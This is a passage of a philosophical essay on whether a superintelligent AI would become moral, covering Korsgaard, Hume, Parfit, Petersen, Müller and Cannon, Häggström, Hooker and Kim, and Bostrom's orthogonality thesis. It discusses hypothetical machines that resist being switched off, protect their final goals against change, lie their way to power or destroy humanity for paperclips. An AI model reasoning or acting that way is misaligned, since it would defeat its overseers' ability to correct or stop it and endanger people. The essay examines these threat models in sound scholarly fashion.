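A modern Kantian can try to do without Kant's two worlds and the fact of reason. In her lectures *The Sources of Normativity*, Christine Korsgaard (1992) argued that anyone who acts is already committed to morality. If she is right, an intelligent agent doesn't need an added moral capacity, because being an agent already commits it to morality.

Korsgaard's argument starts from reflection. An animal that wants food goes for it, but a person can notice that she wants something and ask whether to act on the desire. Once she has asked, the strength of the desire doesn't settle the question, and she needs a reason. Korsgaard thinks reasons come from what she calls *practical identities*, which are descriptions under which people value themselves, such as being a mother, a doctor or someone's friend. A doctor has a reason to get up at night for a patient because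 otherwise she would stop being what she takes herself to be.

People can give up most of these identities, as a doctor does when she resigns. But nobody can give up all of them and go on acting, since she would have no reasons left. Whatever their particular roles, people need some identity because they are reflective creatures who must have reasons in order to act, and this is what Korsgaard means by "humanity". So whoever treats any of her identities as a source of reasons must also value the humanity that makes her need them.

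This argument commits the agent only to valuing her own humanity. Korsgaard had earlier distinguished the categorical imperative from the moral law, which Kant ran together. The categorical imperative tells an agent to act on a maxim that she could will as a law. A consistent egoist can do that by making it his law always to promote his own interests. The moral law also requires the agent to respect other people, so it needs a further argument. The book version, *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), includes a lecture on how people obligate one another. There Korsgaard draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's claim that there can't be a language that only one person could understand, and says that reasons are public in a similar way. If a stranger torments you and you ask how he would like it if someone did that to him, he can't hear your words as mere noise and has to recognise that you are giving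 him a reason.

Korsgaard later changed one of the steps. In *Valuing Our Humanity*, she writes that she no longer needs the general principle that whatever makes all value possible must itself be valuable. That principle is open to doubt, since oxygen also makes all human valuing possible. She now claims that valuing people consists in treating the things they choose and care about as worth having. Anyone who treats her own choices this way therefore already values herself.

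The argument could cover a machine, because "humanity" here doesn't mean belonging to the human species. But the machine would have to be able to step back from its goals and ask whether they gave it reasons, and it would have to be unable to act until it had an answer. The argument's first step wouldn't apply to a system that merely calculated which action would lead to the most scientific progress and then took it. Korsgaard would probably say that such a system doesn't really act, which may be true, but the system would still pursue scientific progress.

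### The coherent Caligula and the "shmagent"

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, describes the philosopher Allan Gibbard's challenge to Korsgaard's argument. Gibbard pointed out that one can apparently imagine a thoroughly coherent Caligula, a tyrant who seeks to maximise suffering in the world. This Caligula has true beliefs and consistent plans, and he is willing to accept his aim as a law for everyone, including people who would make him suffer. To answer Gibbard, a Kantian has to identify Caligula's mistake.

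Korsgaard could say that Caligula goes wrong when he ignores his victims' reasons, but he doesn't have to ignore them. He can understand a cry for mercy perfectly and take it as a sign that he is succeeding. The public character of reasons may guarantee that he understands what his victim is asking for, but it is much harder to see why it requires him to count the request in the victim's favour. A Kantian can also say that Caligula must value his own power to set ends, and that he has no good ground for valuing it in himself and despising it in others. This reply is better because it identifies his mistake as an arbitrary distinction between himself and everyone else. But it succeeds only if consistency forbids that distinction, and the egoist in Korsgaard's own argument draws it consistently.

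In "Agency, Shmagency" (2006), David Enoch grants the Kantian more. He accepts for the sake of argument that every agent is committed to morality, and asks why anyone should care about being an agent. He imagines a "shmagent", a being very like an agent but without the commitment the Kantian says all agents have. Enoch compares being an agent to playing chess. Trying to checkmate your opponent is part of what it is to play chess, but this gives you a reason to try only if you have a reason to play. If someone tells you that you aren't really playing chess, you can accept that and carry on with your own game.

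Kantians reply that people can't opt out of agency the way they can opt out of chess. Luca Ferrero, for instance, argued in 2009 that anyone who asks "Why should I be an agent?" is looking for a reason, and only agents do that, so the person asking has already accepted the commitment. Enoch answered that being unable to leave a game doesn't give you a reason to care about winning it. A prisoner forced to play chess might still see no point in checkmate.

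Between humans, this exchange may well favour the Kantian, since every human taking part is an agent. But an engineer might build a shmagent, which wouldn't need to ask why it should be an agent or win an argument about it, only to be good at reaching its goals. The Kantian reply shows that nobody can coherently *argue* their way out of agency, but not that every powerful system must be an agent to begin with.

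### Hume, and pain on future Tuesdays

Korsgaard concludes much more than the weaker Kantian argument in Chalmers's article needs. That argument requires only that reason rule out *some* final goals because of what they aim at. Hume denied that reason can do even this, in Book 2, Part 3, Section 3 of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739).

According to Hume, reason only works out relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and discovers causes and effects. Neither moves anyone to act without some passion, his word for desires and emotions. A merchant, for example, adds up his accounts because he wants to pay what he owes. Nor can reason oppose a passion directly. Reason discovers what is true or false, but a passion doesn't represent the world as being any particular way. Hume says that being angry no more refers to something else than being thirsty or more than five feet tall does. A passion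 therefore can't be false or conflict with the truth. He concludes that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger.

Hume thinks reason favours neither selfishness nor self-sacrifice, though readers often stop at the previous example and take him to be saying that it favours selfishness. His next example is a man who chooses his own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest discomfort, which Hume says isn't contrary to reason either. On his view, a machine that sacrificed everything for humans would be no more rational than one that ignored them.

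Hume does allow that people may loosely call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a false belief or leads them to choose means that won't work. He says such passions give way to reason as soon as we see the mistake. If I want a piece of fruit because I think it is delicious, I stop wanting it when you convince me that it isn't. Greater intelligence would therefore correct many desires even if Hume is right. A machine that treated people badly because it believed they couldn't suffer would stop once it learned that they could, if it cared about suffering. But a machine that protected people only because it wrongly thought they were useful to science would also stop once it learned the truth. And no amount of learning would change a final goal that rests on no belief, such as scientific progress for its own sake.

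Hume also explains why people think reason controls their passions. Some desires, such as kindness to children and a general wish for good, are so calm that we mistake them for reasoning. If he is right, the thoughtful and decent people who make Kant's view attractive have gentle desires and enough self-possession to act on them, and aren't simply following reason. A machine could have the self-possession without the gentle desires, much like Kant's cold-blooded villain.

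Derek Parfit tried to show that Hume was wrong about final goals. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit describes a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a *future* Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone, but when he plans ahead, he would rather suffer greatly on a Tuesday than have the mildest pain on any other day. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays; the indifference is just a fact about him. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) quotes this passage. Parfit took the case to show that a preference can be irrational because of what it is a preference for. Hume would have had to disagree, since he wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer one's own acknowledged lesser good to one's greater.

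Most people find the man's preference crazy, and this is probably the best evidence against Hume's view in its pure form. It is less clear why the preference is crazy. Petersen recounts Sharon Street's detailed 2009 examination of the case, which calls the indifferent person Hortense. To save a little money on anaesthetic, Hortense schedules painful surgery for a Tuesday. She knows that she will be horrified when the day arrives and will cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Her Tuesday self will remember every detail of the plot. Street describes someone at war with herself. Hortense could instead avoid the trouble by booking the anaesthetic, but then she would behave just like everyone else.

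The conflict could cost her money. Suppose the operation hurts a great deal on Tuesdays and slightly on Wednesdays, and the clinic charges $10 to change an appointment. On Wednesday morning, Hortense pays to move that day's operation to the following Tuesday because she doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. On Tuesday morning, the pain is no longer in the future, so she cares about it and pays to move the operation to Wednesday. If she never anticipates these changes of mind, she spends $20 a week, or $1,040 a year, and never has the operation.

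A Humean can agree that something has gone wrong, because Hortense's preferences don't fit together over time. That criticism doesn't depend on what pain or Tuesdays are worth. We can test whether the *content* of her preference is the problem by supposing that she doesn't mind Tuesday pain even on Tuesdays. Her preferences no longer conflict, and although she is now extremely odd, it is much less obvious that she is irrational. Street's "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" favours Hume. It argues that once we imagine such a person in full and make her coherent, we should accept that her reasons really do differ from ours.

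If Parfit is right, though, that the indifference is irrational even when it is coherent, then at least one final goal is irrational, and the second premise of the weaker Kantian argument is true. This still falls far short of showing that reason requires morality. Parfit's man is irrational, if he is, because he treats his *own* pain differently for no reason except the day of the week. To show that a machine is irrational to ignore *other* beings' pain, a Kantian would have to show that the difference between oneself and others is as arbitrary as the difference between Tuesday and Wednesday. Some moral philosophers have thought it is, but most people find the difference between oneself and others much more significant.

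Bostrom replies without taking a position on whether Parfit's man is irrational. He says only that the man need not be unintelligent. By "intelligence" Bostrom means something like instrumental rationality, and the man could plan flawlessly yet fall short of some fuller standard of reason. Parfit's case therefore doesn't threaten the orthogonality thesis, which is about intelligence. Applied to Chalmers's argument, this means Bostrom can grant that rationality constrains values but deny that intelligence brings that kind of rationality with it.

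Hortense poses a slight problem for this reply. Bostrom himself holds that intelligent agents will usually try to keep their final goals from changing, since an agent that stops wanting something is less likely to get it. Petersen points out that Hortense's planning is far from flawless by this standard, because her priorities change every Tuesday and change back every Wednesday. But this problem affects only agents whose goals conflict over time, and a machine that wants scientific progress every day has no such conflict. To make the argument apply to that machine, a Kantian needs a more demanding kind of coherence than the one Hortense lacks, and Petersen tries to supply it.

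## Later arguments that a superintelligence would be moral

Petersen wrote "Superintelligence as superethical" as a reply to Bostrom. He cites Chalmers's article for its comparison between people and mice and its discussion of personal identity, but not for the passage about Hume and Kant. He knows the Kantian argument, though, and grants that if Korsgaard is right and intelligence requires coherent agency, every superintelligence will be ethical. But he thinks Gibbard's coherent Caligula makes this too controversial to rely on. He argues instead that coherence leads to ethics when a machine also has certain beliefs, which he expects any superintelligence to have. He takes most of his premises from Bostrom, as well as Bostrom's best-known example, a machine that turns people into paperclips because its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

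### Learning what a paperclip is

Bostrom doubts that programmers could write human values into a machine directly. Programming languages have no term for happiness, so someone would have to define it in terms of mathematical operations and the contents of memory registers, and philosophers don't agree on a definition even in ordinary words. Petersen points out that paperclips raise the same problem. The machine would have to determine whether staples count, or C-clamps, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that snap when used. Showing it a sample and asking for more like it doesn't help much, because it still has to work out which similarities matter. It must also decide whether something counts as a paperclip if nobody could ever clip paper with it because the machine has used up all the paper and people. If a paperclip needs some chance of being useful, the machine is much less dangerous.

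If designers can't spell out the goal, the machine has to learn it. Learning an instrumental goal is easy enough, since the machine can keep it if it serves the final goal and drop it if it doesn't. Learning a final goal is harder because of what Petersen calls "Hume's dilemma". If the machine has a reason to revise its final goal, it must be judging that goal by some other standard, and that standard was its real final goal all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything.

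Yet people do seem to learn what to want. Scrooge comes to value good cheer over money, and we think he is better for it. Even if he always wanted happiness and only learned a better way to get it, "happiness" is so vague that most of that learning is working out what it consists of. Petersen therefore adopts *specificationism*, the view that practical reasoning partly consists of making vague goals specific. An agent does this by looking for coherence among its possible goals, the ways of achieving them and its beliefs about the world. Petersen thinks coherence is substantial enough to guide this reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself, which is how he escapes Hume's dilemma.

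If the paperclip machine's goal both required and prohibited clips under 20 nanometres, the goal would be incoherent, and the machine would have to resolve the conflict. If it learned that a material didn't exist, it would stop trying to make clips from that material. But these changes could simply produce a better organised paperclip maximizer. Coherence requires beliefs and goals to fit together, and a machine can often achieve this by changing either.

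Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, describes how this could go wrong. A machine that can revise its goals might adjust its desires to suit its beliefs, the reverse of wishful thinking. He calls this "thinkful wishing" and compares it to someone who can't reach the grapes and decides they were probably sour. The paperclip machine might decide that a paperclip doesn't have to clip anything, since useless ones are easier to make.

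Petersen's 2016 argument also relies on Bostrom's proposal for teaching values to a machine. The machine considers many possible utility functions and weights each by how likely it is to be the right one. The value it assigns to a possible world *w* is

$$\hat{U}(w)=\sum_i U_i(w)\,P(\nu(U_i)\mid w),$$

where *Uᵢ* is one of the utility functions and ν(*Uᵢ*) is the claim that it is the right one. Petersen regards this as a form of coherence reasoning, because the machine uses its beliefs to work out its goals and its goals to decide what to find out.

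This leaves much open, as an invented example shows. Suppose the machine considers only two interpretations of its goal, a crude one that counts anything shaped like a paperclip and a sensible one that counts only useful paperclips. Turning the Earth into paperclips scores 1,000 on the crude interpretation and 0 on the sensible one, while running an ordinary factory scores 10 on both. Even if the machine is 98% confident in the sensible interpretation, destroying the Earth has an expected score of 20, compared with 10 for running the factory. If the sensible interpretation scored the destruction at −1,000 instead, the machine would choose the factory unless it was more than 50.5% confident in the crude one. So the outcome depends heavily on how low the sensible interpretation scores the catastrophe, which is itself a question about values.

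In the 2020 paper, Petersen acknowledges that a machine of this kind doesn't seem to learn its final goal. It has a fixed standard for what makes a utility function the right one, and learns only what meets that standard. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to realise whatever values he has described in an envelope. While it was still guessing at the contents, it would have little reason to harm anyone, because Bostrom probably hasn't asked for harm. But if he had described something cruel, the machine would learn to be cruel. All of this is compatible with Hume's view that reason alone doesn't determine final goals.

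### From a future self to everyone else

Petersen next extends coherence through time, starting from Bostrom's view that a machine has reason to keep its final goals stable. But it isn't obvious what counts as a program's future self, because programs can copy themselves, exchange memories and change their own design. Bostrom suggests that it might sometimes be better to distinguish such agents by their values than by their bodies or memories, and he calls a series of agents connected by their values a "teleological thread". The paperclip machine would have no reason to prefer that a later version of itself, rather than a separate descendant, made the paperclips.

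This helps Petersen with an old objection to basing concern for others on concern for one's own future. If I give something up for my future self, I get the benefit later, but if I give it up for a stranger, I don't. The objection depends on a clear boundary between me and other people. Petersen thinks a machine that could easily be duplicated would see that there is no such boundary.

Petersen then adds his own step by extending the argument to the machine's predecessors. The machine tries to give its successors its own goals, so it should see that its predecessors, including its human designers, tried to give it theirs. Finding out what they wanted is therefore highly relevant to working out what it wants, and may even be the same thing. It can guess that they wanted paperclips for holding paper together, so it settles on making useful ones, which requires that some people remain to use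 them.

Petersen argues that this would hold even with a bad designer. He imagines a mad scientist who wants to turn everything and everyone into paperclips as revenge on her first boss at an office supply store. She has predecessors too, he says, and the machine would see no sharp line between her goals and other people's. It would end up looking for goals that fit coherently with everyone's, and he thinks this reasoning "plausibly just is ethical reasoning". He compares it to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would agree they wanted if they knew more and thought more clearly.

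The step back to predecessors is the weakest in the argument. A machine has a good reason to make its successors share its goals, because this helps to achieve those goals. It has no similar reason to adopt its predecessors' goals, and if those conflict with its own, it has the same reason not to adopt them. A woman whose parents had her to take over the family firm can know what they intended and still become a musician without being incoherent.

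Petersen could reply that his machine has no settled goal to protect, because it is still working out what it wants, and that its makers' purposes are the best evidence it has. But those purposes are evidence of what its makers wanted, and the machine can learn what to want from them only if it already aims to do what its makers intended. Giving it that aim is a large part of the work designers hoped to avoid.

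The step from the designer's goals to everyone's is almost as doubtful. There may be no sharp line between the scientist's goals and her victims', but they can still differ, as day and night do. The machine could also take everyone's goals into account as Caligula does, using them to work out how to frustrate them.

Petersen makes an exception for simple goals. Designers might be able to specify a paperclip exactly, including its alloy, shape and range of sizes. If wanting more of these were enough to get a superintelligence started, it wouldn't have to learn its goal, and he says we would be in serious trouble. He is somewhat inclined to think that no goal this simple could support so much intelligence, but he doesn't rely on this. The exception could be large, since it would include any goal that a computer can measure exactly, such as the balance of a bank account.

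Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be "superethical" at about 30%, because each claim in his argument is plausible but all of them together are much less so. His summary lists five claims he attributes to Bostrom, and his own claim about predecessors makes six. If the six were independent and equally probable, each would need a probability of about 82% for all of them to have a 30% chance of being true. The claim about predecessors deserves a much lower probability. If that claim had a probability of 20% and the others 90% each, the combined probability would be about 12%. By 2020, Petersen was calling his earlier paper the best comfort he could come up with, but "pretty cold" comfort.

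### Two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, do cite Chalmers's Kantian passage. They use it for the contrast between Kant and Hume, but their own argument doesn't require Kant to be right. They reconstruct the usual case for thinking that AI might destroy humanity as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
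2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think that "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. Premise 1 is about *general* intelligence, the kind people have, but much more of it. Premise 2, the orthogonality thesis, is about *instrumental* intelligence, or skill at achieving whatever goals one is given. If the meaning does change, the conclusion doesn't follow.

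They then look for a single meaning of "intelligence" that would make both premises true. If both are about general intelligence, premise 2 looks doubtful, since people have general intelligence and sometimes change their goals after thinking about them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether it was worth doing and stop.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, premise 1 looks doubtful. Programs already play Go far better than any human but threaten nobody, because they deal only with the game. To become dangerous, a chess program would have to look beyond the game and realise that it could win more often by seizing the electricity supply or killing its opponents. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who works out how to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. If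 a machine can think like the general, they see no reason why it should not also consider its own goals.

Müller and Cannon imagine a hugely improved Go program and list 14 thoughts it might have. Under the standard argument, it could have four of them, including that it can't win if it is switched off and that killing everyone would improve its chances, but not the other ten, such as that some things are more important than winning at Go. They think this line is arbitrary. But one of the ten is that stabbing a human hurts and should *thus* be avoided. Any superintelligence could learn that stabbing hurts. Kant and Hume disagree about whether intelligence would also lead it to conclude that stabbing should be avoided, so the list doesn't settle the matter.

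Müller and Cannon also claim that the orthogonality thesis denies any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals. Bostrom's thesis doesn't deny such a relation, since a machine could reflect on its goals for a very long time and still keep them. Dung also defends the thesis against their objection.

They claim only that the usual argument for existential risk fails, and they warn that purely instrumental AI could still do a great deal of damage. They also take seriously the possibility that ethical reflection would lead a superintelligence to conclude that human extinction was for the best. They say that Chalmers grants in footnote 20 that a purely instrumental superintelligence is possible, but he is confident there only about limited systems of this kind.

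### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, since people can. But he argues that it would judge any new goal by the goals it already has. Suppose the paperclip machine considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It will compare the two by how many paperclips each would lead to, and keeping its current goal will usually lead to more.

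Häggström describes a case in which the paperclip machine would change its final goal. A more powerful machine that wants to preserve ecosystems threatens to smash the paperclip machine and destroy every paperclip it finds, but offers to build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the paperclip machine adopts its goal. The paperclip machine accepts because this is the best way to get paperclips. Its reasoning is therefore instrumental even when it changes its final goal, and Häggström suspects that all intelligence is instrumental.

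He also distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to accept it as true. A superintelligent Go program could consider whether killing everyone would be bad. But greater intelligence makes some thoughts harder to accept, such as the thought that the moon is made of green cheese. If the program uses "bad" to mean only "leading to fewer wins at Go", then it is false that killing everyone is bad in itself, and a superintelligence is very unlikely to believe it.

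This explanation fails if some things are bad regardless of the program's goals. Häggström recognizes this and lists three conditions that would have to hold for objective morality to change how the program acts: moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act accordingly. He calls this the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and notes that philosophers disagree about every part of it. He cites a survey of philosophers that Chalmers helped conduct as evidence of this disagreement, but doesn't cite the Kantian passage.

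Häggström is sceptical about the Tall Order but grants that most of his argument fails if it is true. He also admits that his argument is somewhat circular. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the paperclip machine couldn't recognise that ecosystems mattered more, he answered that a machine that recognised this would never have had paperclips as its final goal. This answer assumes that a machine can have a fixed final goal of that kind, which is part of what he is trying to defend.

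Even if the Tall Order were true, people might not survive. If morality required getting as much pleasure as possible from every kilogram of matter, a moral superintelligence would replace human brains with something that produced pleasure more efficiently. Bostrom discusses this possibility and suggests a compromise in which we keep the Milky Way and give up the rest of the accessible universe. The possibility is a problem for Chalmers's premise that a supermoral system is benign.

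Häggström is right about the main point, that being able to reflect on a goal doesn't determine what one will conclude. Müller and Cannon don't show that reflection would reliably lead away from dangerous goals, and the human evidence they appeal to doesn't either, because thoughtful people end up with very different goals and sometimes with terrible ones. The argument for risk requires only that a superintelligence could quite easily have goals incompatible with human survival, not that *any* goal can go with any level of intelligence. One can believe this and still think that reflection would end paperclip maximizing.

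But Müller and Cannon have a point about stable goals. A machine's goals will be stable if its designers build it to maximise a fixed score, but stable goals aren't part of what "intelligence" means, and people aren't built that way. Häggström replies that our flexibility may be a symptom of confusion about what we want. He says the closest human equivalent to the paperclip machine's dedication is the heroin addict who robs his mother. This example doesn't support his argument very well, because many addicts, when they think about it, would prefer not to want heroin.

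Häggström ends up with an intermediate possibility, which he credits to Armstrong. As a machine reflects on its goals and they change over time, there might be a moderate number of goals it could finally settle on, some of them good for humans and some not. If the orthogonality thesis is true, it could settle on almost any goal, and if the Tall Order is true, there is probably only one. In the intermediate case, designers couldn't give a superintelligence whatever lasting goal they liked, but they could try to start it close to a good one. This is much like the conclusion of Chalmers's weaker argument.

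### Autonomy as something to build

John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim of Carnegie Mellon University offer a more directly Kantian argument, although they don't cite Chalmers. In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2019), they define a truly autonomous machine as one that acts on coherent reasons, and argue that such a machine can't be unethical. They use "independence" for what people usually call autonomy in machines, which is operating without human control.

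They start by distinguishing action from mere behaviour. Chemistry and biology fully explain why a mosquito bites. A human action has an explanation of that kind too, but we can also explain it by the person's reasons. Hooker's 2018 preprint, also called *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, gives the example of a household robot that hasn't done the dishes. When its owner asks why, it says its mechanic found rust in its joints and advised it to avoid water. If it can routinely explain itself like this, its owner can reasonably treat it as an agent, even if she could also predict everything it does from its program.

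Hooker and Kim think ethics comes from the requirement that reasons must be coherent to explain an action. If a reason justifies my action, it must justify the same action for anyone else it applies to. A lie told for convenience therefore fails in the same way as Kant's false promise. Hooker and Kim conclude that the liar's reasoning contradicts itself, so it can't explain what she did, and what she did wasn't really an action. Their principle does allow some lies, such as when office workers in Amsterdam told the Nazi police that they didn't know where Anne Frank's family was. The workers wanted to keep the hiding place secret, and it would have stayed secret if everyone with the same reason had lied, even if the police had stopped believing them.

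Hooker and Kim also address reasons that are suspiciously narrow. The designer of a self-driving ambulance could let it use its siren without an emergency, but write a separate instruction for every route and time of day. Each instruction would pass the test, because it applies so rarely that other drivers would still respond to sirens. But the real reason behind all of them is to transport patients faster, and if every ambulance used its siren for that, drivers would ignore sirens. So this test, like Kant's, has to apply to the real reason. A neural network's output is only a cause of what the machine does, so the designers would have to make the system produce reasons as well.

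Hooker and Kim's second principle is respect for the autonomy of others. If I override your plans for some reason, you might one day have the same reason to override mine. By acting on that reason, I endorse your doing the same to me, and so contradict my own decision. They conclude that truly autonomous machines won't take over or oppress us in unethical ways.

Hooker and Kim's thesis doesn't predict how a superintelligence would behave. If a very intelligent machine lied its way to power, they could keep their thesis by saying that the machine was independent but not autonomous, and that it was merely behaving. Such a machine would be Enoch's shmagent, and denying that it was autonomous wouldn't make it less dangerous. Hooker and Kim partly accept this, since they urge lawmakers to make sure that independent machines are autonomous too. They call building an autonomous machine "an extremely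 daunting challenge" and think that people may manage it only for limited tasks such as driving or housework. To support Chalmers's scenario, they would have to show that intelligence brings this kind of autonomy with it, which they don't claim. In a preprint, Hooker even admits that some machines, like some children, will turn out to be "clever scoundrels".

Their principles might also permit more than people would like. They say coercion that prevents only unethical behaviour doesn't violate anyone's autonomy, so a robot may grab your arm if you try to steal a phone. A superintelligence that prevented every lie and theft on Earth would satisfy this principle, but many people would feel it had taken over.

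Later work in this tradition is mostly about how to design ethical machines. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) distinguish teaching machines what people prefer from teaching them ethics. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) turns Kant's formula of universal law into a logic that an artificial agent could use to derive duties. Both approaches require people to give the machine its ethics.

### Moral truths and evolved values

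Some recent writers still hope that a machine could discover morality on its own. *Against Coercion* (2026) calls this "natural alignment" and suggests that it could happen if moral truths are as real as mathematical ones. In that case, there would be "a decent chance" that humans and AI would agree about morality. Agreement would not be certain, because nobody has settled what the moral truths are or how humans or machines discover them.

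The forum essay *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* gives a more detailed argument based on mathematics. To take over the world, an AI would have to understand calculus, and it would surely know that there can't be married bachelors. These aren't facts about the natural world, and the essay argues that if an AI can discover them, there is no reason why it couldn't discover moral facts too.

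But a machine has a reason to get its mathematics right whatever its goals are. If a machine that makes paperclips gets its calculus wrong, its factories won't work and it will make fewer paperclips, whereas a mistake about whether suffering matters wouldn't reduce its output. It would have to learn what people believe about morality in order to predict what they do, but it could do this without working out whether those beliefs are true. So even if moral facts exist, a machine pursuing other goals wouldn't have the same reason to discover them as it has to learn mathematics.

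*Against Coercion* then makes a stronger claim, that if AI systems are agents and morality is objective, they will depart from human values only where the values people tried to give them are mistaken. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's account of free will, which holds that we can break moral rules, unlike physical laws, and that this is why we deserve blame when we do. An AI with the same freedom could know the moral truth and act against it.

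*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the orthogonality thesis for a different reason. It calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it completely separates intelligence from values. In living things, knowledge and values evolved together, since both serve survival and growth. But the orthogonality thesis also covers machines that people design, and these needn't develop as organisms did. The evolutionary connection also doesn't favour morality. Cats, for example, evolved a good understanding of mice without becoming kind to them. An AI whose intelligence developed alongside a drive to survive and grow might well compete with people for space and energy, which was one of Chalmers's worries.

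Not all Kantians expect intelligence to make machines moral, either. In *Can AI Will?*, Jo argues on Kantian grounds that a moral agent must be able to ascribe desires to itself, and that this matters in a way that cognitive abilities, where AI already rivals people, do not. The philosopher Oluwaseun Damilola Sanwoolu thinks that transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, could do the equivalent of practical judgement and allow AI to form Kantian maxims. But she explains in the University of Kansas' *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds* that acting like a moral agent doesn't make a machine one. On her view, designers might get machines to follow Kantian principles without making them moral agents, but the machines' good behaviour would then depend on the design and couldn't be expected to follow from their intelligence.

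## The Humean reply: intelligence without moral motivation

If Hume was right, greater intelligence never guarantees better final goals, and Chalmers's Kantian scenario fails. But critics of the scenario don't have to show that Hume was right. Two years after Chalmers's article, Bostrom argued for much the same conclusion from weaker assumptions in "The Superintelligent Will". He cites Chalmers only in a footnote about drives that advanced AI systems might share, so he wasn't answering the Kantian passage. His orthogonality thesis has still become the usual answer to arguments like it.

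Bostrom begins by warning against imagining machines as people. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to have had very different personalities, but their brains would look nearly identical. Human minds are a small cluster among all the minds that could exist. Even an alien would probably have some familiar goals, such as getting food or protecting its young, because it evolved. A machine need not have any of these goals, and its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay.

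The words "more or less" in the thesis allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a machine that urgently wanted to be stupid and could modify itself wouldn't stay intelligent for long. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis doesn't imply that engineers would find it easy to give a superintelligence the goal they chose.

### Doing without Hume

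Hume claimed that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. This helps Bostrom because it blocks the objection that a very intelligent machine would learn moral truths and that knowing them would move it to act.

Bostrom then explains how the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and moral beliefs do motivate. A machine might believe that killing people is wrong, and be somewhat motivated by that belief, but have a much stronger desire for scientific progress. Or it might never form the belief, since a system can perhaps be extremely intelligent without acquiring beliefs of this kind. A sufficiently alien machine might not even have anything like beliefs and desires, and still be very good at finding ways to reach a goal.

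A commentator in *Superintelligence 9*, an online discussion of the orthogonality thesis, has trouble imagining the alien machine but finds it much harder to rule out a machine that never forms the belief. A Kantian would probably object most to the machine with the overriding desire, because it seems irrational to recognise a decisive reason not to kill and then kill anyway.

Bostrom can agree because, as in his reply to Parfit, his thesis is only about instrumental rationality. He says a machine could have flawless instrumental rationality but lack the faculty needed to understand moral facts, even if every fully rational agent would understand those facts and thereby be motivated to act on them. He focuses on instrumental rationality because he wants to predict what powerful systems would do, and a system could have an enormous influence on the world while falling short of some philosophical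 standard of reason.

Bostrom therefore rejects premises 1 and 5 of Chalmers's arguments, which connect intelligence with rationality. He takes no position on premises 2 and 6, which connect rationality with values and morality. Armstrong describes the orthogonality thesis as similar to Hume's but narrower, because it replaces "reason" and "morality" with the thinner concepts of intelligence and final goals. He says that "efficiency" might be a better word than "intelligence". So a Kantian could accept the thesis without giving up anything Kant said about reason. Kant's example of a supremely rational being that never suspects there is a moral law would fit the thesis well.

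### Why a machine would protect its goals

Chalmers thought that a sufficiently intelligent system might reject its predecessors' values as irrational. Bostrom expects the opposite in most cases, because an agent that keeps its final goals is more likely to achieve them.

A machine that could make a million paperclips a year for 100 years would make 99 million fewer if it switched to staples after the first year. Bostrom thinks that preserving goals matters even more to such machines than survival, since an exact copy would pursue the same goals just as well.

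Bostrom describes cases in which an agent would change its final goals. It might make honouring its agreements a final goal, so that others could trust it and do business with it. It might change a goal because other agents care what its goals are. It might delete part of a goal that took up a lot of memory and would rarely affect its decisions. Or it might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. None of these agents gives up a goal because it recognises that the goal is bad, and even the last becomes compassionate only because it already wanted to be.

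People are harder to fit into this picture. Someone who doesn't particularly like children might decide to have one, knowing she will come to love the child for its own sake. Bostrom suggests she may already want to become a person who cares about someone in that way. He also thinks people often let their goals drift because they don't know exactly what their goals are.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality doesn't *require* an agent to keep its goals. Before the machine switches its goal from paperclips to staples, it makes paperclips as it should. After the switch, paperclips are no longer its goal, so it never neglects a goal it has at the time. They don't dispute that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely.

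A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* replies with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal after the first day unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it, and the wall never gets finished. The critic says Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and pressing is a necessary means to it. This seems right if Marian cares about the wall itself, but is less clear if she only cares about achieving whatever goal she has at the time.

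Another participant in the discussion distinguishes these two kinds of agent by what they maximise:

$$\sum_t V_{t_0}(s_t) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_t V_t(s_t).$$

Here *s*ₜ is the state of the world at time *t*, *V*ₜ is how the agent values states at that time, and *t*₀ is the present. An agent that maximises the first sum judges the whole future by its present values, so it will protect those values. An agent that maximises the second judges each moment by the values it will have then. The participant points out that this second agent would want to switch immediately to a goal that was very easy to achieve. Southan answers that his argument doesn't assume the second formula. He claims only that when an agent abandons its goal, none of its own goals is left unsatisfied.

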